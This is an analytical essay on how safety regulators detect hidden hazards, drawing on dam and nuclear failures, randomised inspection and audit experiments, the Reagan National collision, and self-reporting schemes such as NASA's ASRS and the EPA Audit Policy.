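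Michigan's programme also had limited expertise. The reviewers praised the two engineers' experience with dams, but noted that they were not necessarily highly expert in structures or soils. The manager specialised in hydrology, the study of how water moves through rivers and land, and had never designed or built a dam. The programme had rarely hired outside specialists. The Edenville dam failed because of loose soil, and additional generalists would have been no more likely than the existing staff to recognise the danger.

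Each kind of shortage calls for different spending. More inspectors can make more visits. A database that flags overdue replies costs much less than an engineer and may keep more warnings from being lost. A regulator that faces a question about soil once every few years may do better to keep a specialist on contract than to employ one.

### A thousand reports and 50 investigations

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 describe true precursors. The proportion is close to what the NRC's first large precursor study found. A quick screen flags 8 of the 10 precursors, along with 99 of the other 990 reports. Staff have time to investigate only 50 of the 107 flagged reports. If they pick these at random and recognise every precursor they investigate, the number they find will on average be:

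50 × 8/107 ≈ 3.7

Screening rejected two precursors, and about four more went uninvestigated because nobody had time. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Reports flagged | Reports investigated | Precursors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Twice as many investigations | 107 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Enough staff to investigate every flagged report | 107 | 107 | 8.0 |
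| Screen raises 42 false alarms instead of 99 | 50 | 50 | 8.0 |
| Screen catches all 10 precursors, with the same false alarms | 109 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Screen catches all 10 precursors, with twice the false alarms | 208 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Wider reporting duty brings 1,000 more reports, 2 of them precursors | 208 | 50 | 2.3 |
| Investigators recognise only half the precursors they see | 107 | 50 | 1.9 |

More staff help a great deal at first, because the regulator finds one more precursor for about every 13 extra investigations until it has investigated all 107 flagged reports. After that, new staff would have to work through the 893 reports that the screen rejected, which contain only two precursors, or about one in 450.

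A screen with fewer false alarms helps as much as more than doubling the number of investigations. If a more sensitive screen catches every precursor but doubles the false alarms, the regulator finds fewer precursors than before, because staff spend more of their 50 investigations on harmless reports. A wider reporting duty can also reduce the number of precursors found, unless the regulator improves its screening or hires more people.

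Expertise matters about as much as the number of staff here. If investigators recognise only half the precursors they see, a regulator that hired enough people to investigate all 107 reports would find four precursors. It could find almost as many by training its existing staff to recognise every precursor they see, although no real training would work that well.

Real investigators start with the reports that look worst instead of choosing at random. They will therefore do better than the example if dangerous reports look serious, but worse if the danger looks routine, as boric acid did to the staff who kept cleaning it up at Davis-Besse.

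### How much do inspectors miss?

In the example, we know how many precursors there are. A real regulator knows only what its inspectors have recorded, so it can't count what they missed. The economist Jonathan Feinstein tackled this problem in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

The share of inspections that record a violation depends on two things:

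share with a recorded violation = share with a real violation × chance that the inspector detects it

If inspectors record a violation in 20 per cent of inspections, it could be that 20 per cent involved a violation and the inspectors detected them all, or that 40 per cent did and the inspectors missed half.

Comparing inspectors can help separate the two explanations. Suppose one inspector records violations in 40 of 100 inspections and another in only 20 of 100, at plants that are otherwise alike. The second inspector misses half of the violations if the first misses none, and more than half if the first also misses some, because there were then more than 40 to find.

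Feinstein's statistical model does this for many plants and inspectors at once. It relates the chance of a violation to the plant's characteristics, and the chance of detection to the inspector and the inspection. Feinstein also included abnormal events at the plants to examine how they were connected with violations. He concluded that a substantial number of violations went undetected and that some inspectors were much better than others at finding them.

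The estimate depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The model counts every recorded violation as real, and if the NRC sent its toughest inspectors to its worst plants, what looks like a difference between inspectors could be a difference between plants. The data are decades old, and most violations of NRC rules are not precursors to an accident. But the finding that inspectors differ is useful for judging staff numbers, because a count of inspectors doesn't show how good each one is.

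The value of extra visits also depends on whether inspectors miss the same things. If each inspector has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fault, and their mistakes are independent, two visits will find it 75 per cent of the time and three visits about 88 per cent. If they all learned that a dry slope is safe, more visits won't help them find a fault in a dry slope, which was roughly the situation at Edenville.

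### What happens when inspectors visit more often?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators usually send inspectors where they expect trouble. Heavily inspected workplaces can therefore look more dangerous even if the inspections are helping. Two studies avoided this problem because the workplaces inspected were selected at random.

California's workplace safety regulator inspects some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have selected but did not. Afterwards, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the others, and their injuries cost 26 per cent less. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms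 lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The injury figures came from insurance claims, so they may have fallen because inspected firms discouraged workers from claiming. The large fall in costs makes this less likely, because a minor injury is easier to hide than an expensive one. But the study can't separate the effect of the inspector's advice from that of fines or the fear of another visit. It also measured common injuries, often from hazards that an inspector can see, such as an unguarded machine. It is weak evidence about whether inspectors would notice a rare and hidden danger like loose sand inside a dam.

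In the second study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, on an experiment with 960 plants. They roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of the plants. The regulator continued to choose its usual inspections, but the extra ones went to plants in that half at random.

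The regulator cited the plants in the treatment group for far more violations, but the plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not clearly fall. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual inspections did, and the regulator reserved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit could therefore expect only a letter, which was evidently not enough to make it spend money on cleaner equipment.

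Duflo and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded. They estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those the regulator thought dirtiest might get ten. The model also suggested that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra inspections comes directly from the experiment.

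The results from California and Gujarat are compatible. The California study compared workplaces that got a random inspection with those that did not, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to plants that the regulator was already free to inspect. The first inspection of a neglected site probably has more effect than an additional visit to a plant whose owner already knows what the regulator will and won't punish.

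The Gujarat experiment gives some support to the NRC's cuts, since inspections aimed at the right places achieved much more than random ones. But the NRC has to know its plants well to aim inspections, and at Davis-Besse a good rating had led it to send fewer inspectors to a plant with a corroding reactor. The California study is a reason not to judge inspections only by what they find. If plants keep their emergency equipment in order because an inspector is coming, the inspector will find little wrong, and the NRC may conclude that it can safely stop inspecting.

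### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the Federal Aviation Administration's data had contained warning signs. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that the NTSB identified 15,214 events in which aircraft came close to each other, 85 of them serious.

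The FAA regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization, so it did not depend on an outside firm for evidence in this case. This largely removed the usual problem of a regulator knowing less than the firms it oversees. The NTSB found that the Air Traffic Organization had several opportunities to identify the risk of a collision between aeroplanes and helicopters at the airport.

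The FAA reviewed the close encounters case by case, which can hide a pattern because each case may have its own explanation, such as a helicopter flying slightly too high or a pilot failing to see another aircraft. Someone has to put the cases on one map to see that a helicopter route runs too close to the path of aeroplanes landing on a particular runway. The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had.

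NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that helicopter operators and the airport's air traffic controllers had raised concerns about known areas of conflict, and that the FAA did not act on their recommendations. The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the position of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to review the routes and available data regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

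More analysts might have helped the FAA review the 15,214 events before the collision, but one person could have carefully studied the 85 serious ones. The FAA needed to assign someone to do that and report the result to a manager who could move the route. Moving a helicopter route is also far cheaper than rebuilding a spillway, so a lack of money is a weak explanation for the delay.

FedScoop reports that the Army was unaware of some of the risks around the airport, and that poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department contributed to the accident. More staff at either organisation would not necessarily have improved this sharing.

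The 85 events look more alarming now than they would have in 2024. To judge them then, an analyst would have needed to know how many flights there were and how often aircraft came equally close at other airports. A case-by-case review leaves out that comparison. The failure to act on the controllers' warnings is harder to excuse, because the warnings concerned a specific place and came from people who worked there every day.

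### Where more staff would have helped

Michigan's dam safety regulator, EGLE, is the best example of a regulator that needed more people. With six more colleagues, its two engineers might have finished checking Edenville's spillway sooner and had more time to act before the dam collapsed. They would still have faced an owner without money and residents who wanted to keep their lake, and they would probably not have examined the slope that failed.

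The case for more staff is weaker at Davis-Besse, because the inspectors already had most of the evidence. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had passed on everything they saw, the agency would not have acted unless it considered the signs a significant safety concern. One corrosion specialist would have helped more than several additional inspectors, provided that managers listened.

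Oroville shows that a well-funded regulator can make the same mistakes. California spends more on dam safety than any other state. It spent $21 million in 2017 and $24 million in 2023, when the average state spent about $1.57 million. Its regulators inspected Oroville regularly and still accepted the mistaken description of the rock.

The evidence suggests that regulators missed more of these signs through a lack of expertise and follow-up than through a shortage of inspectors to make visits. This judgement is based on a few well-investigated disasters, which may understate the value of visits because no one holds an inquiry when an inspector prevents a dam failure by noticing a blocked drain.

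Many known dangers also need repairs rather than more inspectors. At the end of 2023, states rated 2,434 of their high-hazard dams as poor or unsatisfactory, meaning officials had already recognised a safety problem or could not rule one out. ASCE's *Dams* (2025) puts the cost of repairing the country's non-federal high-hazard dams at $37.4 billion. According to ASDSO, officials in some states can do nothing if an owner ignores a repair order.

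Michigan has tried to deal with both problems. Between 2022 and 2025 it granted $44.5 million to 56 projects to repair, remove or study dams. But the grants have ended, and Michigan EGLE cites estimates that the state needs more than $1 billion. In April 2026 floodwater rose to within five inches of the top of the Cheboygan Dam. As of May, bills before the legislature would raise design standards and require more frequent inspections, but would not provide any money.

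In *How dam safety has changed 5 years after the mid-Michigan floods* (Homsi, 2025), Luke Trumble, who runs Michigan's dam safety unit, explained the limits of hiring. He said his larger staff could follow up problems more actively but could not demand bigger spillways than the law required. If the legislature raised the standard, he added, some dams that now comply would fall out of compliance, and his unit would have more enforcement work.

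## Will a firm report a problem that may cost it money?

A regulator with few inspectors has to rely on firms to report their own problems. A firm that reports a problem may have to pay a fine, close for repairs or defend lawsuits, and if it keeps quiet, the regulator may never find out. The firm has more reason to report if the regulator is likely to discover the problem anyway.

### The basic calculation

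Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out a simple model of this choice. Suppose a firm has broken a safety rule and nobody outside has noticed. If it keeps quiet, the regulator will find the violation with probability p and impose a fine F, so silence costs pF on average. If the firm reports the violation, it pays a penalty r and the regulator doesn't investigate it. A firm that cares only about its average cost will report if:

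r ≤ pF

If a firm that hides a problem has a 20 per cent chance of being found out and fined $5 million, staying silent costs it $1 million on average. The firm will therefore report the problem if the penalty for reporting is $1 million or less.

Kaplow and Shavell showed that a regulator loses no deterrence if it sets the penalty for firms that report themselves at exactly pF, the probability of being caught multiplied by the fine. A firm deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost as before, so the same firms break it. But the regulator saves money because it no longer has to investigate the firms that report. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine.

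If the regulator sets the penalty below pF, firms still report, but breaking the rule becomes cheaper, so more firms will break it. A regulator that waives the penalty altogether gives up some deterrence in return for the reports.

How much work a confession saves the regulator depends on how it looks for violations. If it knows that one of ten factories has spilled a chemical into a river, a confession ends the search. If it is checking ten factories for a fault that any of them might have, a confession saves it only one inspection. If a police officer is watching a road for speeding drivers, confessions save no work, because the officer has to stay there however many drivers confess.

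Handling the reports also costs money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigation costs $50,000 and that the regulator would have investigated each violator with a probability of 0.2. Each report then saves the regulator $10,000 in investigation costs on average. But the regulator now also has to collect payments from the 80 per cent of reporting violators it would never have investigated. The scheme saves money only if collecting a payment costs less than $12,500 ($10,000 divided by 0.8).

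In the model every violator reports, but Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why this doesn't happen in practice. They thought the discount for owning up was often too small. A firm may underestimate the risk of discovery, or not realise that it uses a regulated chemical and has broken a rule. It may also know that its violation is unusually hard to find.

### When disclosure itself is expensive

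At a dam or a nuclear plant, the penalty may be a small part of what a firm loses when a problem comes to light. The model can include these other losses as a cost c, such as a shutdown or lawsuits, which the firm bears whenever the problem becomes known, whether it reports the problem or the regulator finds it. This extension and the numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Kaplow and Shavell. The firm now reports if:

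r + c ≤ p(F + c)

If p = 0.2, F = $5 million and c = $2 million, silence costs the firm 0.2 × ($5 million + $2 million) = $1.4 million on average. Reporting costs it $2 million even if the regulator charges no penalty, so the firm keeps quiet.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects whoever reports a problem from some or all of the penalties for it. Here even a complete safe harbour would not get the firm to report, because the firm is more worried about the shutdown than the fine. The table shows what else would have to change, assuming the penalty is already zero.

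| Change | Average cost of silence ($ million) | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Does the firm report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.0 | No |
| Chance of discovery rises from 0.2 to 0.29 | 2.03 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Fine rises from 5 to 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Only just |
| Cost of disclosure falls from 2 to 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Only just |
| Regulator contributes 0.6 towards the firm's costs | 1.4 | 1.4 | Only just |
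| Delay raises the cost of later discovery from 2 to 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Only just |

Raising fines is the easiest change to write into law, and regulators can also punish concealment separately, as the NRC can when a nuclear owner gives it inaccurate information. But a fine has little effect on a firm that can't pay it. Boyce Hydro had about $68,000 a year left from its four dams, so a fine of $8 million would have deterred it no more than one of $5 million.

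Raising the chance that a problem is discovered requires inspectors, or workers willing to complain. Inspections can therefore lead firms to report problems, as well as finding problems directly, which is a reason for caution about the NRC's 38 per cent cut in baseline inspection hours. In the example, a firm that reports its problems would stop if the chance of discovery fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

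Regulators can also reduce the cost of disclosure. They can let an owner delay a repair until a planned shutdown if waiting is safe, or help pay for the repair. Both measures have dangers. FirstEnergy got extra time at Davis-Besse when the reactor head was already badly corroded, and a subsidy may reward owners that neglect maintenance.

c can be much larger than F, as it was at Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the shutdown and restart, and about $33 million on penalties and related payments. Even with a complete safe harbour, an owner that expected both sums would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was at least about 95 per cent. FirstEnergy did not make this calculation, because it didn't know about the cavity, and an earlier report would have led to a much cheaper repair. If a hazard gets worse with time, as in the last row of the table, the owner has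 a stronger reason to deal with it early.

An owner may repair a fault without reporting it, avoiding both the fine and the publicity. Other owners with the same equipment then don't learn about the fault.

A firm can also avoid having to decide whether to report a problem by not looking for one. If it must report everything its own tests reveal, each test could lead to a large bill. A strict duty to report may therefore leave the regulator with less information, unless the law also requires the tests.

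### The reporting system for pilots

The best-known safe harbour protects individuals. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

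The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Anyone can use it to report a hazard or an incident, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a system run by the agency that can punish them.

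FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what reporters get in return. The FAA will not ask NASA for the reports, and with two exceptions, for crimes and accidents, it will not use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record it. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
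- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme with its own terms.

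Suppose a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and the FAA identifies the aircraft from radar. If the pilot has reported the mistake to NASA in time, the FAA can record a violation against the pilot but can't ground them for it. If the pilot makes another such mistake two years later, reporting it to NASA will not prevent a penalty.

NASA also protects reporters by removing their names. The top part of each form, called the identification strip, carries the reporter's name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy, so the reporter has the only proof of who sent the report. The analysts delete other details that could identify anyone involved, and NASA destroys the original.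 However, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

In the model, the FAA's waiver reduces r to zero and NASA's secrecy reduces c. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign also doesn't have to pay to replace it. The success of such a system is therefore weak evidence that a similar promise would persuade a dam owner to report a fault that will cost millions to repair.

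NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of NASA's monthly safety newsletter, reports that it received 11,992 in June 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of these, and mechanics sent 289. The total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million by April 2026.

Analysts can't study all of these reports closely, so they sort every one into broad categories and choose only some for detailed analysis and entry in the public database. InvestigateWest, a non-profit news outlet, once reported that the system's budget had not grown since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20 per cent of reports.

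If a report describes a serious hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It issued 35 alerts in June 2026. In 2023, the Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about its taxiway markings by promising to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would think the marked pavement was in use. But NASA can't order anyone to act. The newsletter also printed a report from a controller who had seen a small aircraft cross the path of a jet landing at Teterboro, New Jersey. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. Controllers at Reagan National had also warned about a known danger before the 2025 collision.

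### What the number of reports can show

A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report. The number of reports depends on both:

reports = events × share of events that someone reports

Suppose there are 100 near misses in one year and people report 30 per cent of them. The next year there are 60, and people report 60 per cent. The number of reports rises from 30 to 36, although near misses have fallen by 40 per cent. Several people may also report the same event, so NASA's analysts combine their reports into one record.

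The number of reports NASA received fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, then rose to 106,087 by 2023. The pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so the drop is weak evidence about how safe each flight was.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a smaller voluntary programme for charter and business flights, had a similar difficulty in 2025. Reports to its programme fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none. The season, better training and safer flying could have contributed, but ACSF acknowledged in its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) that fewer people might have taken part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought this more likely because reporting elsewhere remained high, with NASA receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

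The promise of immunity also affects which events people report. A pilot who thinks the FAA has seen them make a mistake has a strong reason to write to NASA within 10 days. A mechanic who notices a badly written manual has much less to gain from reporting it. Violations that show up on radar may therefore make up a larger share of the reports than of hazards in general.

NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users. Still, a detailed report can show how an accident might happen, and several independent reports of confusion about the same approach are good evidence that the approach is confusing. If the reports are accurate, the number of separate events they describe is also a minimum for how often the problem occurred. To estimate the actual rate, a regulator needs a count of all flights and records that don't depend on anyone's decision to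 report, such as radar tracks.

### Firms that disclosed violations to the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered firms a comparable bargain since 1995, under a programme called the Audit Policy. Its basic terms, according to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, are that the agency reduces or waives civil penalties if a firm discovers a violation through a documented self-audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days.

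*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) notes that the offer excludes repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm. A firm that finds a violation outside a systematic audit programme gets only a 75 per cent reduction in the part of the fine that reflects the violation's gravity. Critics complained that the policy was only a guideline, so a firm that disclosed had no enforceable right to a lower fine. The FAA's ban on using pilots' reports is firmer because it is in a federal regulation.

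Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, reviewed studies showing that firms report their own violations when they fear discovery. In their own work on the EPA's Audit Policy, they found a similar pattern. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

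The model predicts this, since each of these factors except size would raise a firm's estimate of p, and size may do so too if regulators watch large plants more closely. But other research found no sign that inspections and enforcement led companies to use the policy more.

Firms that disclosed violations also seem to have behaved better afterwards. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms which also committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of a well-run firm and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this shift.

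An earlier version of the research, a 2008 working paper, distinguished more sharply between facilities with good and poor compliance records. Facilities that committed to self-policing had on average fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence for this was strong among facilities with good records, but there was none among those with poor records. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of every firm that discloses a problem may therefore be wrong to do so for firms with poor records, which most need watching.

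This evidence does not prove that disclosure caused the improvement. Firms chose whether to disclose, and a new manager who takes the rules seriously might both report old violations and clean up the plant. Fewer inspections can also make a firm's compliance record look better because inspectors have fewer chances to find violations, though this explains a fall in pollution incidents less well.

### The case against leniency

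Critics of safe harbours argue that firms use them to report trivia. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that firms disclosed under the Audit Policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. They concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern a firm's reporting duties than its emissions. They questioned the EPA's claim that the number of disclosures showed the policy was working.

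The comparison is partly unfair to the policy, because it excludes violations that may cause serious harm. The EPA's inspectors also have good reason to look for serious violations, so their cases will seem more important. And paperwork matters to a regulator that depends on firms for its information. Companies had failed to give the EPA 11,000 studies of toxic substances, although we don't know how many contained anything alarming.

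Even so, the extended model gives a reason to expect that waiving penalties alone will tend to bring in reports of minor problems that are cheap to fix. Missing paperwork costs little to correct, while a serious leak may require a new treatment plant, so a firm can afford to admit the first and may still hide the second.

Firms may also confess to something small in order to avoid an inspection that would reveal something large. Kaplow and Shavell dealt with this in a version of their model that has several violations of different seriousness. Their solution is to inspect firms that report nothing most often, firms that report minor violations less often, and only those that report the worst violation not at all. If R is the penalty for reporting the worst violation, r the penalty for the one that the firm reports and S the largest total penalty that the regulator can impose, the chance of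 an inspection should be:

(R − r) / (S − r)

With R at $1 million and S at $5 million, a firm that reports nothing has a 20 per cent chance of being inspected, and a firm that reports a minor violation with a $500,000 penalty has an 11 per cent chance. If the second firm is hiding the worst violation, it pays $500,000 now and an average of $500,000 later, the same $1 million that an honest report would have cost. The EPA was therefore right in principle to inspect self-reporting firms less often, provided that it still inspected those that had admitted only minor violations.

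Another objection is that a safe harbour lets people escape punishment by reporting only when they expect to be caught. A pilot can wait until the ninth day, just before the FAA's deadline, to see whether a controller noticed a mistake, and a firm can disclose a violation just before it expects an inspector. Kaplow and Shavell propose reducing the penalty a lot when the authorities have little evidence and only slightly when they already have plenty. The FAA's deadline is a rough version of this rule.

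The FAA limits the deterrence lost by waiving penalties by excluding deliberate violations and anyone with a recent violation on record. Waiving the penalty for an honest mistake probably weakens deterrence very little, since the pilot did not choose to make it. The concern is greater for firms, which often decide how much to spend on preventing violations. If disclosure costs a firm little and carries no penalty, the firm has less reason to spend that money. A firm that faces an expensive shutdown still has a reason to spend it, even if the regulator imposes no penalty.

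Secrecy is harder to defend, because passengers might reasonably want to know which airline's pilots keep reporting exhaustion, and NASA removes the details that would identify it. In return, anyone can search the accounts in NASA's database, so researchers, pilots and journalists can study problems that people might never have reported if they had to give their names publicly.

That exchange works well when the lesson is general, as with a misleading instrument that many aircraft carry, but badly when the danger is in one place. People living below a dam need to know that their dam has a weak slope, and a report with the location removed is no use to them. If the regulator publishes the location, it also identifies the owner, who then faces the lawsuits and lost income that made silence attractive.

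## What can engineers, auditors and workers tell a regulator?

An owner that doesn't report a crack in its dam still has to give other people access to the dam. Engineers calculate whether it will stand, auditors certify it, and workers see it every day. They won't have to pay for the repair, so a regulator that hears from them directly depends less on managers, who will have to pay.

Engineers, auditors and workers have their own reasons to stay silent. An auditor who reports a fault may lose the client. An engineer employed by the firm may lose a promotion, and a worker may lose a job and be unable to find another in the industry. The person who reports the fault bears these losses, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, such as people who live below a dam.

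### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, whose pollution regulator also took part in the experiment with extra inspections. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

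As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred audit firms from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false readings. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it gave them little more than a formal review.

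*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment covering the 2009 and 2010 audits of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers changed the audit arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the plants.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | Experimental system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
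| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the readings | Very few | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also took samples at some plants audited under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

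Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also reported that 73 per cent of plants had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84 per cent. Auditors had falsely passed about 29 per cent of readings. Under the experimental system the figure was about 5 per cent, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors can't explain the result.

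About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the experimental group than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

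Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This was probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters, which had also limited the effect of the extra inspections. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

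Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the experimental group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and checks have less effect if an auditor still gains business from a reputation for leniency. They tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Better auditors could not tell the regulator anything about the roughly three in ten plants that filed no audit.

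Gujarat made random assignment part of its rules in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined audits of 26 plants from 2017 to 2019 and reported in *Other important issues* that some of the auditors' readings did not match the regulator's. Only six audits calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The regulator had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018.

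Those 26 plants included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment, so the findings are not a direct test of the 2015 reform. They do suggest that choosing auditors at random is not enough if the regulator doesn't follow up on what the auditors write.

### The certificate at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil liquefied and collapsed. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable.

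The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, which hired and paid TÜV SÜD to certify the dam. Mine owners had to send Brazil's mining agency a declaration of stability twice a year and stop operating any dam that did not have one, as Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains. A refusal to certify the dam would have cost Vale far more than the audit fee.

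In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote to colleagues that the dam's factor of safety against liquefaction would probably be below 1.3, the minimum they were using, and that strictly speaking they could not sign if it was. He expected Vale to press them to sign anyway. They eventually calculated a factor of 1.09, and TÜV SÜD signed.

*TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, a case summary by the campaigning organisation Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes the calculation method behind the dam's stability declaration as new and faulty. Brazilian prosecutors allege that TÜV SÜD certified the dam to avoid losing Vale as a client. They also say that an earlier consultancy, Potamos, had calculated a similarly low safety factor before Vale turned to TÜV SÜD. Vale and TÜV SÜD both deny knowing that the dam was unsafe.

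TÜV SÜD argues that the dam was stable when it issued the declarations and that its subsidiary followed Brazilian rules. It also points out that government inspectors raised no concerns two months before the collapse, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certificate caused it. Refusing to certify the dam should have stopped operations there, although it would not have made the dam stronger. The mud buried a dining hall and many people at work in the mine. The claimants argue that a refusal would also have led to evacuations and public warnings.

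The courts have been slow. The criminal trial in Brazil opened on 23 February 2026, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), a statement from ECCHR, a human rights group that helped file a complaint in Germany. The statement lists 16 accused. In January, the public news agency Agência Brasil (2026) reported 15 accused, 11 of them from Vale and 4 from TÜV SÜD. Hearings are due to run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury.

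On 7 April 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence, Agência Brasil reported. In June the Superior Court took up requests that could void the criminal proceedings, according to *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026). The proceedings were still under way in December, when one of the accused engineers testified in a civil case in Munich.

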